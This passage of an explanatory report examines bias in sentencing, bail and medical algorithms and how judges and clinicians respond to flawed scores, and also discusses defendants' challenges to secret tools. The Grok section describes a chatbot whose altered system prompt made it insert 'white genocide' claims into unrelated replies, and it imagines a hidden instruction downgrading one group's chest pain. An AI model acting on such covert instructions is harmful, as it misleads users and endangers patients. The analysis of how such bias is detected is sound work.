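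Most of the innocent people's ratios stayed far below 1. Each version of the program wrongly linked a person to a sample 23 times, so the rule did not increase the number of false links in this test, but it did change which people were wrongly linked. A defendant whose ratio rose above 1 because of the rule would have had no way to find out.

The experts disagree about whether the rule favoured the prosecution. Buckleton testified that it affected both sides about equally. James Curran, a statistician who also testified for the prosecution, said his own research had found that it did not uniformly harm the defence. Neither group is entirely independent. Matthews and colleagues include defence lawyers and experts who had criticized FST. Buckleton helped create the program that replaced FST, and Curran wrote an earlier program on which the laboratory partly modelled FST.

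Matthews and colleagues found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage defendants, and blamed a careless repair. Buckleton and Curran also argued against deliberate deception, pointing out that comments in the code explain the rule clearly, which someone trying to hide it would hardly have written. This is a good argument, but nobody outside the laboratory could read the comments while the code was secret. The fairest reading is that a developer made an undisclosed change for technical reasons that happened to alter the evidence against some people. Chun ruled that the jury could hear the FST result and that the defence could raise the 0.97 rule in cross-examination. According to Buckleton, the rule had not removed anything in that case.

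### Race in kidney-function formulas

Developers sometimes disclose the choices that critics later call biased. For more than two decades, US laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that included a published adjustment for Black patients.

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a high level usually means that they are filtering poorly. Measuring the filtration rate directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. The formula that many of them adopted after 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Researchers had obtained this number from a regression on patients whose filtration rate they had measured directly. The formula's weights came from data, as those of the Public Safety Assessment did, but they were fixed and public.

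The researchers included race because Black participants in their studies had, on average, a higher measured filtration rate at the same creatinine level. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but there was little evidence for this. The formula also required someone to decide who was Black, and it applied the same adjustment to everyone in that category.

A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay care. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If two women of the same age have the same creatinine level and the white woman's estimate is 18, the Black woman's is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. The white woman can join the list now, but the Black woman has to wait until her kidneys get worse to start accruing time.

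In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that doesn't use race. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients whose place on the transplant waiting list had been delayed by the old formula and to credit them with the lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received credit, an average of about two years each. The evidence of harm is unusually direct because hospitals could recalculate the old estimates and work out when each patient would have qualified.

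Removing race did not make the estimates accurate for everyone. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the formulas with direct measurements. The figures are median errors in the usual units, millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

| | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
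| 2009 formula with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old formula overestimated Black participants' kidney function, as critics had said, but deleting the race term would have produced a larger error in the other direction. The new formula divides the error between the groups, with estimates that are too low for Black patients and too high for other patients. Estimates that are too low can lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in healthy people or prescribe too little of a drug, and estimates that are too high can delay treatment.

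Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, along with creatinine reduces the conflict. Formulas that combined the two were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups, even when they left out race. Other branches of medicine are also giving up tools that adjust for race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

### Race norms in the NFL concussion settlement

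An adjustment for race also affected who received money from the National Football League (NFL). Under a brain-injury settlement that took effect in 2017, retired players with dementia could claim compensation. Doctors tested players' memory and reasoning and compared the scores with norms, which are tables of typical scores for healthy people of a similar background. The norms could account for race as well as age, sex and education. The adjustment was calculated from published tables rather than by a machine-learning model.

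Average scores in the Black comparison group were lower. Suppose the average is 50 for white people and 44 for Black people, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A player counts as impaired if he scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below his group's average. If a white player and a Black player each score 33, the white player counts as impaired because he is 1.7 standard deviations below his group's average, but the Black player does not because he is 1.1 below his.

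Neuropsychologists had developed race norms to avoid mistaken diagnoses. If worse schooling lowers a healthy person's score, comparing him with people who had better schools could make him look ill. That is a reasonable concern in a clinic, where someone wrongly diagnosed with dementia might lose his job or independence. In the settlement, a diagnosis brought compensation, so the same adjustment harmed the people it was meant to protect. It also relied on the assumption that a Black player had started from a lower level, although usually nobody had tested him before his injuries.

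The settlement's documents referred to demographic norms, but the practice drew little public attention until two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. Davenport had won an award, and the league had appealed because his doctor had not used the race norms. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2021 but sent the lawyers to mediation. The league and the players' lawyers then agreed to stop using race, and the judge approved the change in March 2022.

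The settlement's administrators rescored old tests without adjusting for race. In August 2022 the Associated Press reported that 61 men whose claims had failed now qualified for dementia awards, and that nearly 250 more had a milder impairment that entitled them to further benefits. The men's answers were the same as before, so the change in norms alone explains the different results.

### When a race term corrects for poor records

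Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* that race can still belong in a medical formula, despite these reversals. Their reason is that the same entry in a medical record can mean different things for different groups.

Suppose a disease occurs in 6% of people who have an affected relative and 2% of people who do not. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 300 have such a relative, but the records are less complete for the group of Black patients.

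| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Affected relative on record | 270 | 120 |
| No affected relative on record | 730 | 880 |
| True risk if none is on record | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Estimate without race | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Estimate with race | 2.2% | 2.8% |

A record with no affected relative is stronger evidence of lower risk for a white patient than for a Black patient, because 180 of the 880 Black patients with no affected relative on record do have one. A model that doesn't use race has to give the same estimate to everyone with no affected relative on record. If a clinic offered screening at an estimated risk of 2.6%, it would offer it to none of these 880 patients, although their average risk is above that level.

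The researchers tested the idea with data on 77,836 adults who had no history of colorectal cancer when the study began. A family history of the disease predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants. A model that did not include race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

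The kidney formula and the cancer model both adjust for race, but the first made Black patients look healthier and the second made them look more at risk. Whether an adjustment helps patients depends on its direction, what a higher score leads to, and the label. The cancer model predicts a cancer diagnosis, which is a fairly reliable label, and uses race to compensate for a faulty input. If the label is biased, adding race can make the prediction worse, as adding neighbourhood did in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof about arrests. In the Optum model, which predicted spending, a race term could have lowered Black patients' scores further.

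A race term is a crude correction because it adjusts for the average quality of a group's records. A Black patient with a complete family history gets the same adjustment as one with no recorded history. A hospital with better records would need a different adjustment, or none. Asking patients more carefully about their relatives would help with both problems, but a model built today has to use existing records.

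### The lack of a proven case in a learned model

There is no publicly proven case of a developer secretly biasing a learned model used for sentencing or diagnosis. Audits of COMPAS and of Optum's spending model found disparities, but no document or testimony has shown that either company intended them. Researchers have demonstrated deliberate bias, for example through data poisoning, but only in experiments.

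The closest public example comes from outside criminal justice and medicine. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change violated its policies. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. This explanation is xAI's own, and the company did not name the person responsible.

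By this account, the change affected only Grok's instructions, so a check of its training data would not have revealed it. Users noticed within hours because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction to treat one group's chest pain as slightly less urgent would be much harder to notice, since each answer could look reasonable by itself. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare the answers for many similar patients from different groups.

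The lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that secret bias is rare. Investigators uncovered the opioid deal and the FST rule by using legal powers to obtain documents or code, where they could read about a payment for a menu option or find a line with the number 0.97. A developer who biased a model by choosing its training cases, or by picking the harshest of many equally accurate models, would leave no such line in the finished product. The evidence would be in emails, discarded versions and training records, which outsiders rarely see.

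A learned model produces a number, and ordinary rules turn that number into a recommendation. A developer or operator who wants a biased result can change those rules without interfering with the training. In 2017, ICE could have replaced its points system with a carefully trained neural network and still removed "release" from the list of recommendations without changing the network.

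## How judges and clinicians respond to biased outputs

Researchers have studied whether scores influence judges by comparing real court decisions made with and without the scores. In medicine, they have mostly given clinicians archived or invented cases for which the researchers know the right answers.

### Recommendations to release in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky judges set bail by telephone. A court officer described the defendant and the incident and gave a risk level of low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The level came from a checklist of points, not a learned model, and the state had used such scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. That June, a new law required judges to consider the level and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants,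 who made up about 90% of cases. Judges could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words.

Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a brief that Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac wrote for the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson also found that judges gradually returned towards their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. Her study compared outcomes before and after the law, which also changed arrest practices, so some of the effect may have other causes.

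*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. In 142,089 cases, the recommendation made lenient bail (no money bail) 17.5 percentage points more common for white defendants and 9.4 points more common for Black defendants. Before the law, about 30% of each group had received it. These effects are larger than Stevenson's four points partly because Stevenson measured release rather than bail, and some defendants had already been paying their bail and going home.

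Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some racial gap would have appeared even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright puts that gap at 3.3 percentage points, but the actual gap in lenient bail was 9.3 points. The judges' departures from the recommendations therefore added more to the gap than the scores did.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges, which can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose that after the law, a rural judge with 900 white and 50 Black defendants grants lenient bail 20 percentage points more often, while a city judge with 300 white and 150 Black defendants grants it five points more often. Together, their lenient bail decisions rise by about 16 points for white defendants and 9 points for Black defendants. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response to the law,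 the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Among judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants, the response to the law was about four points smaller. These figures deserve some caution because Albright's 2025 version no longer has a section on race.

Judges may follow a recommendation because they learn something about the defendant from it or because it protects them from blame if the defendant commits a crime. To separate these explanations, Albright (2025) looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges already knew that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%, which favours the explanation that judges want protection from blame. In borderline cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common.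 Removing "release" from the immigration detention tool had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction.

Judges elsewhere have responded more as reformers wanted. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) found that a large Texas county detained fewer people before trial after it adopted a risk score, and that poor defendants accounted for most of the change.

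### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a points-based risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with weights derived from past cases. The state wanted to avoid imprisoning the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise have gone to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used state sentencing records to study how judges responded to the score.

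After Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but neither incarceration nor reoffending fell detectably. Stevenson and Doleac, who reported these results in a 2019 working paper, also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Virginia did not introduce the tool at random, so other changes in sentencing could have hidden a small benefit.

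Age explains part of the result. Young people reoffend more often and so get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and continued to do so. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high score out of prison may agree with the prediction and still think prison is wrong for him.

The abstract of Stevenson's 2021 talk (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) mentions racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it. Albright cites the Virginia study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. If so, equalizing the scores would have removed only part of the disparity.

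### A randomized trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence about judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined which cases came with a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor points score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and judges received the PSA only for even-numbered cases. It came with a recommendation for either cash bail, which a defendant must pay to get out, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

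In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge did not see it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
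| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them slightly more often, both for cash bail and for signature bonds, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. If the tool wrongly recommended cash bail instead of a signature bond for 100 people, and judges responded to these mistakes as they did to other recommendations, they would block most of the errors, but about 12 more of the 100 people would get cash bail.

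The researchers also asked whether judges made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They could not calculate the judges' error rates, because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They could still compare decisions made with and without the PSA, because random assignment had made the two groups of defendants alike on average. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and judges give 750 of them signature bonds. Without the PSA, 150 of the 750 get into trouble and 600 do not. With it, 140 do and 610 do not. Both groups contain the same number of people who would get into trouble on a signature bond, so judges with the PSA must have imposed cash bail on ten more of them and ten fewer of the others, making 20 fewer mistakes.

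In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in mistakes for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, either overall or when they examined white and non-white defendants separately. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little effect on existing racial differences in bail decisions, but found hints that it made judges stricter with high-risk men and more lenient with women.

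If the court had simply applied the PSA's recommendations, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, especially on non-white defendants. Judges made the decisions in every group in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for this difference, but for non-white defendants every value in the range showed more unnecessary cash bail under the recommendations. The threshold for recommending cash bail explains part of the difference, since the PSA recommended it in 36% of cases and judges who had not seen the PSA imposed it in 25%. A more lenient local rule for turning scores into recommendations might have done better with the same scores. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

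Judges in Dane County protected some defendants from a tool that was too severe, particularly towards non-white people. This result covers only one county and roughly 40% of the trial's cases, and it relies on recorded offences, which depend on policing.

A trial can also change the behaviour it measures. A judge who sees the PSA in half of cases might begin to apply its criteria in the other half, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to a score, and examined how this could distort the estimated effect.

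It is also hard to tell whether a judge who departs from a score has a good reason, since a hearing can reveal things no dataset contains. A related trial in four Utah counties avoids this problem. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that judges there made the first decision about release online from written files, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw.

### What an algorithm could do if judges obeyed it

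The best-known case for using algorithms in bail decisions comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model, built from many decision trees, on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss court. They estimated that if the model had chosen whom to release, the city could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Most of the benefit remained when they required the model not to raise the Black and Hispanic shares of the people in jail.

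These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. But a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is not on record, such as a remark in court about leaving the state, in which case the model would underestimate that person's risk.

The researchers checked this by comparing judges who receive similar cases but release different shares of defendants. They started with the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, since the records showed what these people did after release. The model then picked which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. Its choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' extra detentions did. This check doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally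 good at noticing things that are not on record.

Another assumption is that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. The Virginia study suggests they also care about other things, such as mercy for young defendants, which a simulation like this one would count as a mistake. Using missed court dates as the outcome does have an advantage, though. Courts record one for every released defendant who fails to appear, so this label depends less on where police patrol than an arrest does.

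The simulation also assumes that the model's decisions take effect, but no court in these studies let a model decide. In Kentucky, only about a ninth of the extra releases expected under full compliance occurred. The New York estimate may therefore be a fair measure of how well a model can rank defendants but a poor prediction of what will happen when a court uses one. The estimate does not contradict the Dane County result, because the PSA is a much simpler tool and the researchers had tuned the New York model's threshold to match the judges.

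### Clinicians who saw deliberately biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested how clinicians respond to false AI outputs. The study could do this because it used written cases, whereas no court would let researchers give judges false scores about real defendants. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states assessed whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray.

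Clinicians first assessed two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, half of them from a deliberately biased model. For example, the biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over and of heart failure to anyone with obesity. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of coloured maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, these maps could highlight irrelevant areas, such as bone.

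| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, about four times as much as ordinary models raised it. Maps meant to explain the model's output recovered only about two of those points, and this difference could be due to chance. A map that highlighted bone should have been a clear warning in a search for pneumonia, but most clinicians did not treat it as one. About two thirds of clinicians said they had not known that such models could be systematically biased.

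The study overstates the danger in one way, because half of the predictions clinicians saw came from a model built to mislead them. On the other hand, a hospital's model might make the same mistake for years, and three biased cases are too few for anyone to tell that a model relies on age.

Other research also gives little reason to rely on explanations. In an experiment summarized in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced it, but the additional increase with the map was not statistically significant. The review considered only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

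A clinician may trust a clear explanation of a wrong answer, so high ratings from users are not good evidence that an explanation works. A better test is to show clinicians faulty explanations without telling them the explanations are faulty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this test in 10 cases, shuffling the list of reasons for an insulin dose. Ten cases are very few, but hospitals could run the same check on more cases before relying on explanations as a safeguard.

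### An even-handed model and an uneven result

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased advice, whereas Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested advice that was about equally accurate for everyone. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries and showed them photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases. The doctors could name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. A neural network then suggested a diagnosis, which they could make their leading diagnosis, add to their list or ignore.

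Without help, dermatologists listed the right disease 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. These rates are low partly because the doctors had only one picture and could not question the patient. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients.

The network was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. Primary-care doctors improved less on dark skin than on light skin, so the gap in their accuracy between the two grew by five percentage points. The gap among dermatologists did not widen significantly.

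One possible explanation is that doctors need to know what a disease looks like on dark skin to judge whether a suggestion is plausible, and that primary-care doctors are less likely to know this. Auditing the network alone would not have revealed a problem, because the disparity appeared only when its suggestions went to doctors who could judge them better for some patients than for others.

The doctors in Groh and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong suggestions much better than Jabbour's clinicians did, replacing a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists adopted a wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%. One likely reason is that Groh's doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the network's, while Jabbour's clinicians saw the prediction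 as they were still deciding. The experiments also differed in their diseases and scoring, so a direct test of this explanation would be useful.

The order of the software's buttons also changed how often doctors listed the network's suggested diagnosis first, by nine percentage points. When the order discouraged this, assisted dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 12 percentage points less accurate. A developer could therefore affect diagnoses without changing the network.

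### Trials with language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a percentage. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. They randomly assigned each doctor to see either a white man or a Black woman, who described the same symptoms. The doctors answered questions about the case, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose about equally for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial covered only one case and a small group of doctors. The model's advice was also generally good, so the trial did not test whether doctors would catch biased advice.

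In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to bad advice from AI. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The errors were not specific to any group of patients, but a doctor who misses a plain mistake seems unlikely to catch a subtle one that affects only some patients.

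Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but doctors may check them less. Groh and colleagues found some evidence of this with an artificially improved version of their network, which was right 84% of the time. On images for which both versions gave the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their answers in 47% of cases with the improved version and 40% with the ordinary one. For primary-care doctors, the figures were 61% and 54%. The doctors had learned from earlier images to trust the improved version more, and they did so even when its suggestions were no better.

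### When people follow advice

Judges in these studies were much more willing than clinicians to ignore a tool, but differences between the studies could explain some of the contrast. The judges made real decisions about people, often with information that the tool lacked. Most of the clinicians answered questions online, where they could not examine the patient and following a suggestion had no consequences.

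Judges and clinicians also have different reasons to follow or reject a model's output. A diagnostic model is designed to identify the disease, which is also the clinician's goal, so a clinician who feels unsure has good reason to accept its suggestion. A judge has to weigh more than risk, and may accept that a defendant is high-risk but still object to cash bail, or accept that he is low-risk but worry about being blamed if he commits a crime.

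Judges also tended to stay close to their courts' existing practice, which makes it hard to say in general whether human review removes bias. Judges in Dane County had usually given signature bonds, which are less severe than cash bail, and they rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail. This prevented unnecessary cash bail that would have fallen especially on non-white defendants. Kentucky judges had usually set money bail, and they often rejected recommendations to drop it. They relaxed this practice mainly where fewer defendants were Black.

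Jabbour's results suggest that clinicians pass on a large part of a model's bias, and Groh's suggest that they can add a disparity when the model has none. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors can reduce the bias they pass on by asking for their own diagnosis before it shows them the model's. This would not have prevented the disparity in Groh's study, because the doctors there did give their own diagnosis first. To find such a disparity, the hospital would have to compare the doctors' final diagnoses across groups of patients, with and without the model.

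## What defendants and patients can discover and challenge

When a judge or doctor accepts a faulty score, the person it describes is often the only one with a strong reason to question it. Eric Loomis tried to challenge his scores in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high-risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

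The prosecutor urged the judge to use the chart anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

### The ruling in Loomis's case

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score described a group of people rather than him, that it took his sex into account, and that he could not check it because its vendor, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis and the judge had the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, so he could point out a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

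A defendant can find wrong answers this way, but not a flaw in the formula that uses them. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, Loomis could have confirmed that all 21 answers were correct without discovering the problem.

The dispute about sex shows how little the parties and the court knew about how COMPAS worked. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court did not establish which was true. It allowed either use, reasoning that taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate.

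The court did restrict COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. A sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

- the vendor keeps secret how the score weighs each factor;
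- the score can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developer intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings call for caution but don't explain how to adjust the scores. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the law professor Brandon Garrett's observation that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. They add that a judge who wants to give a defendant credit for a drug treatment programme not counted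 in the score needs to know how much the defendant's age and record added to that score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers for both sides could answer few of the judges' questions about how it works. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, despite her objection.

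Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without the score. A judge can almost always say this, and a defendant cannot disprove it. If it is true, the score was of little use to the court. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### An answer that nobody corrected

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found what appeared to be a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not get it changed. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who worked for the city's Legal Aid Society, describes his case in *Code of Silence* (*Washington Monthly*, 2017). He had been in custody since he was 16 for his part in a robbery in which a car dealership employee died. By 2016 he had served 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board denied him release that July, citing his high COMPAS score for prison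 misconduct.

Question 19 on the form is whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who assessed Rodríguez ticked "yes". The form covers the official disciplinary record separately, so the answer to this question is the assessor's opinion.

Rodríguez could see the answer to question 19 but not how much it affected his score. He worked that out by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except on that question. Another man's answer to it changed from "yes" to "no" when staff reassessed him, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

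The staff member agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before Rodríguez's next hearing. Nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and the board released him. A high score therefore did not rule out parole, and the error may not have caused the first refusal. But he had needed other prisoners' printouts to learn something he could have worked out in minutes from a published formula.

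Six years later, Fordham law professor Martha Rayner criticized the board for using a COMPAS tool whose workings remained hidden, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

Sometimes a risk score contains no error for a prisoner to correct. ProPublica describes Calvin Alexander, who had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record as his parole hearing in Louisiana approached. None of this could lower his score on TIGER, the state's risk assessment, because it uses only facts that a prisoner cannot change. A new law had made a low score a condition of parole.

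### Tools not tested on Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, has spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools were checklists and points scores, not machine-learning models. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous people.

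The prison service had known of this concern for years. According to Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service told Ewert in 2005 that it would review its tools, and in 2007 two courts relied on that promise when they dismissed his case. The service never completed the research.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly for Ewert. Seven of the nine judges held that the prison service had broken a statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The other two thought this duty covered facts such as a prisoner's age and record, but not the validity of a test.

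Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including discrimination, because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. He would have needed evidence from the research that the prison service had failed to do. The ruling now requires the authorities to show that such tools work for Indigenous prisoners, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018).

### Wrong inputs, untested tools and biased models

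Rodríguez and Ewert needed different information, and neither man's would have been enough to prove that a model is biased.

| Fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A wrong input | The person's own answers and the weight of each |
| An untested tool | The results of a test on similar people, or the fact that there are none |
| A biased model | Scores and later outcomes for many people in each group, and how the outcomes were recorded |

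Any prisoner can look up the published formula for PATTERN, the risk score used in US federal prisons, and check his own total. But he could not learn from the formula that PATTERN overpredicts reoffending by Black men relative to white men, which only a follow-up of released prisoners could reveal. That follow-up would not have helped Rodríguez, whose problem was a single box ticked on a form.

Researchers can test a tool locally even when its formula is secret. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* covers four years of records from a New Mexico jail. It recommends continual retesting because jails and the people in them change.

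### The case for secrecy and the replies

A patent expires after 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention, but a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it. Vendors say that disclosure would let rivals copy their products and would discourage investment. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA program TrueAllele, made this argument in the case of Michael Robinson, who faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania. The judge refused Robinson's request for the source code, partly because Perlin might otherwise decline to testify for the prosecution. Robinson's lawyers never saw the code, but the jury acquitted him.

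Northpointe, now called equivant, also argues that every agency using its products already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. It accuses critics of misdescribing COMPAS. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 COMPAS questions assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

Both statements may be true, but the person being scored is not an agency, and secrecy makes mistakes about the formula more likely. For example, Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation in which the violence score changed with age in a straight line, while Florida data suggested a curve. When Rudin and colleagues pointed this out, the company replied that the equation was only an informal description.

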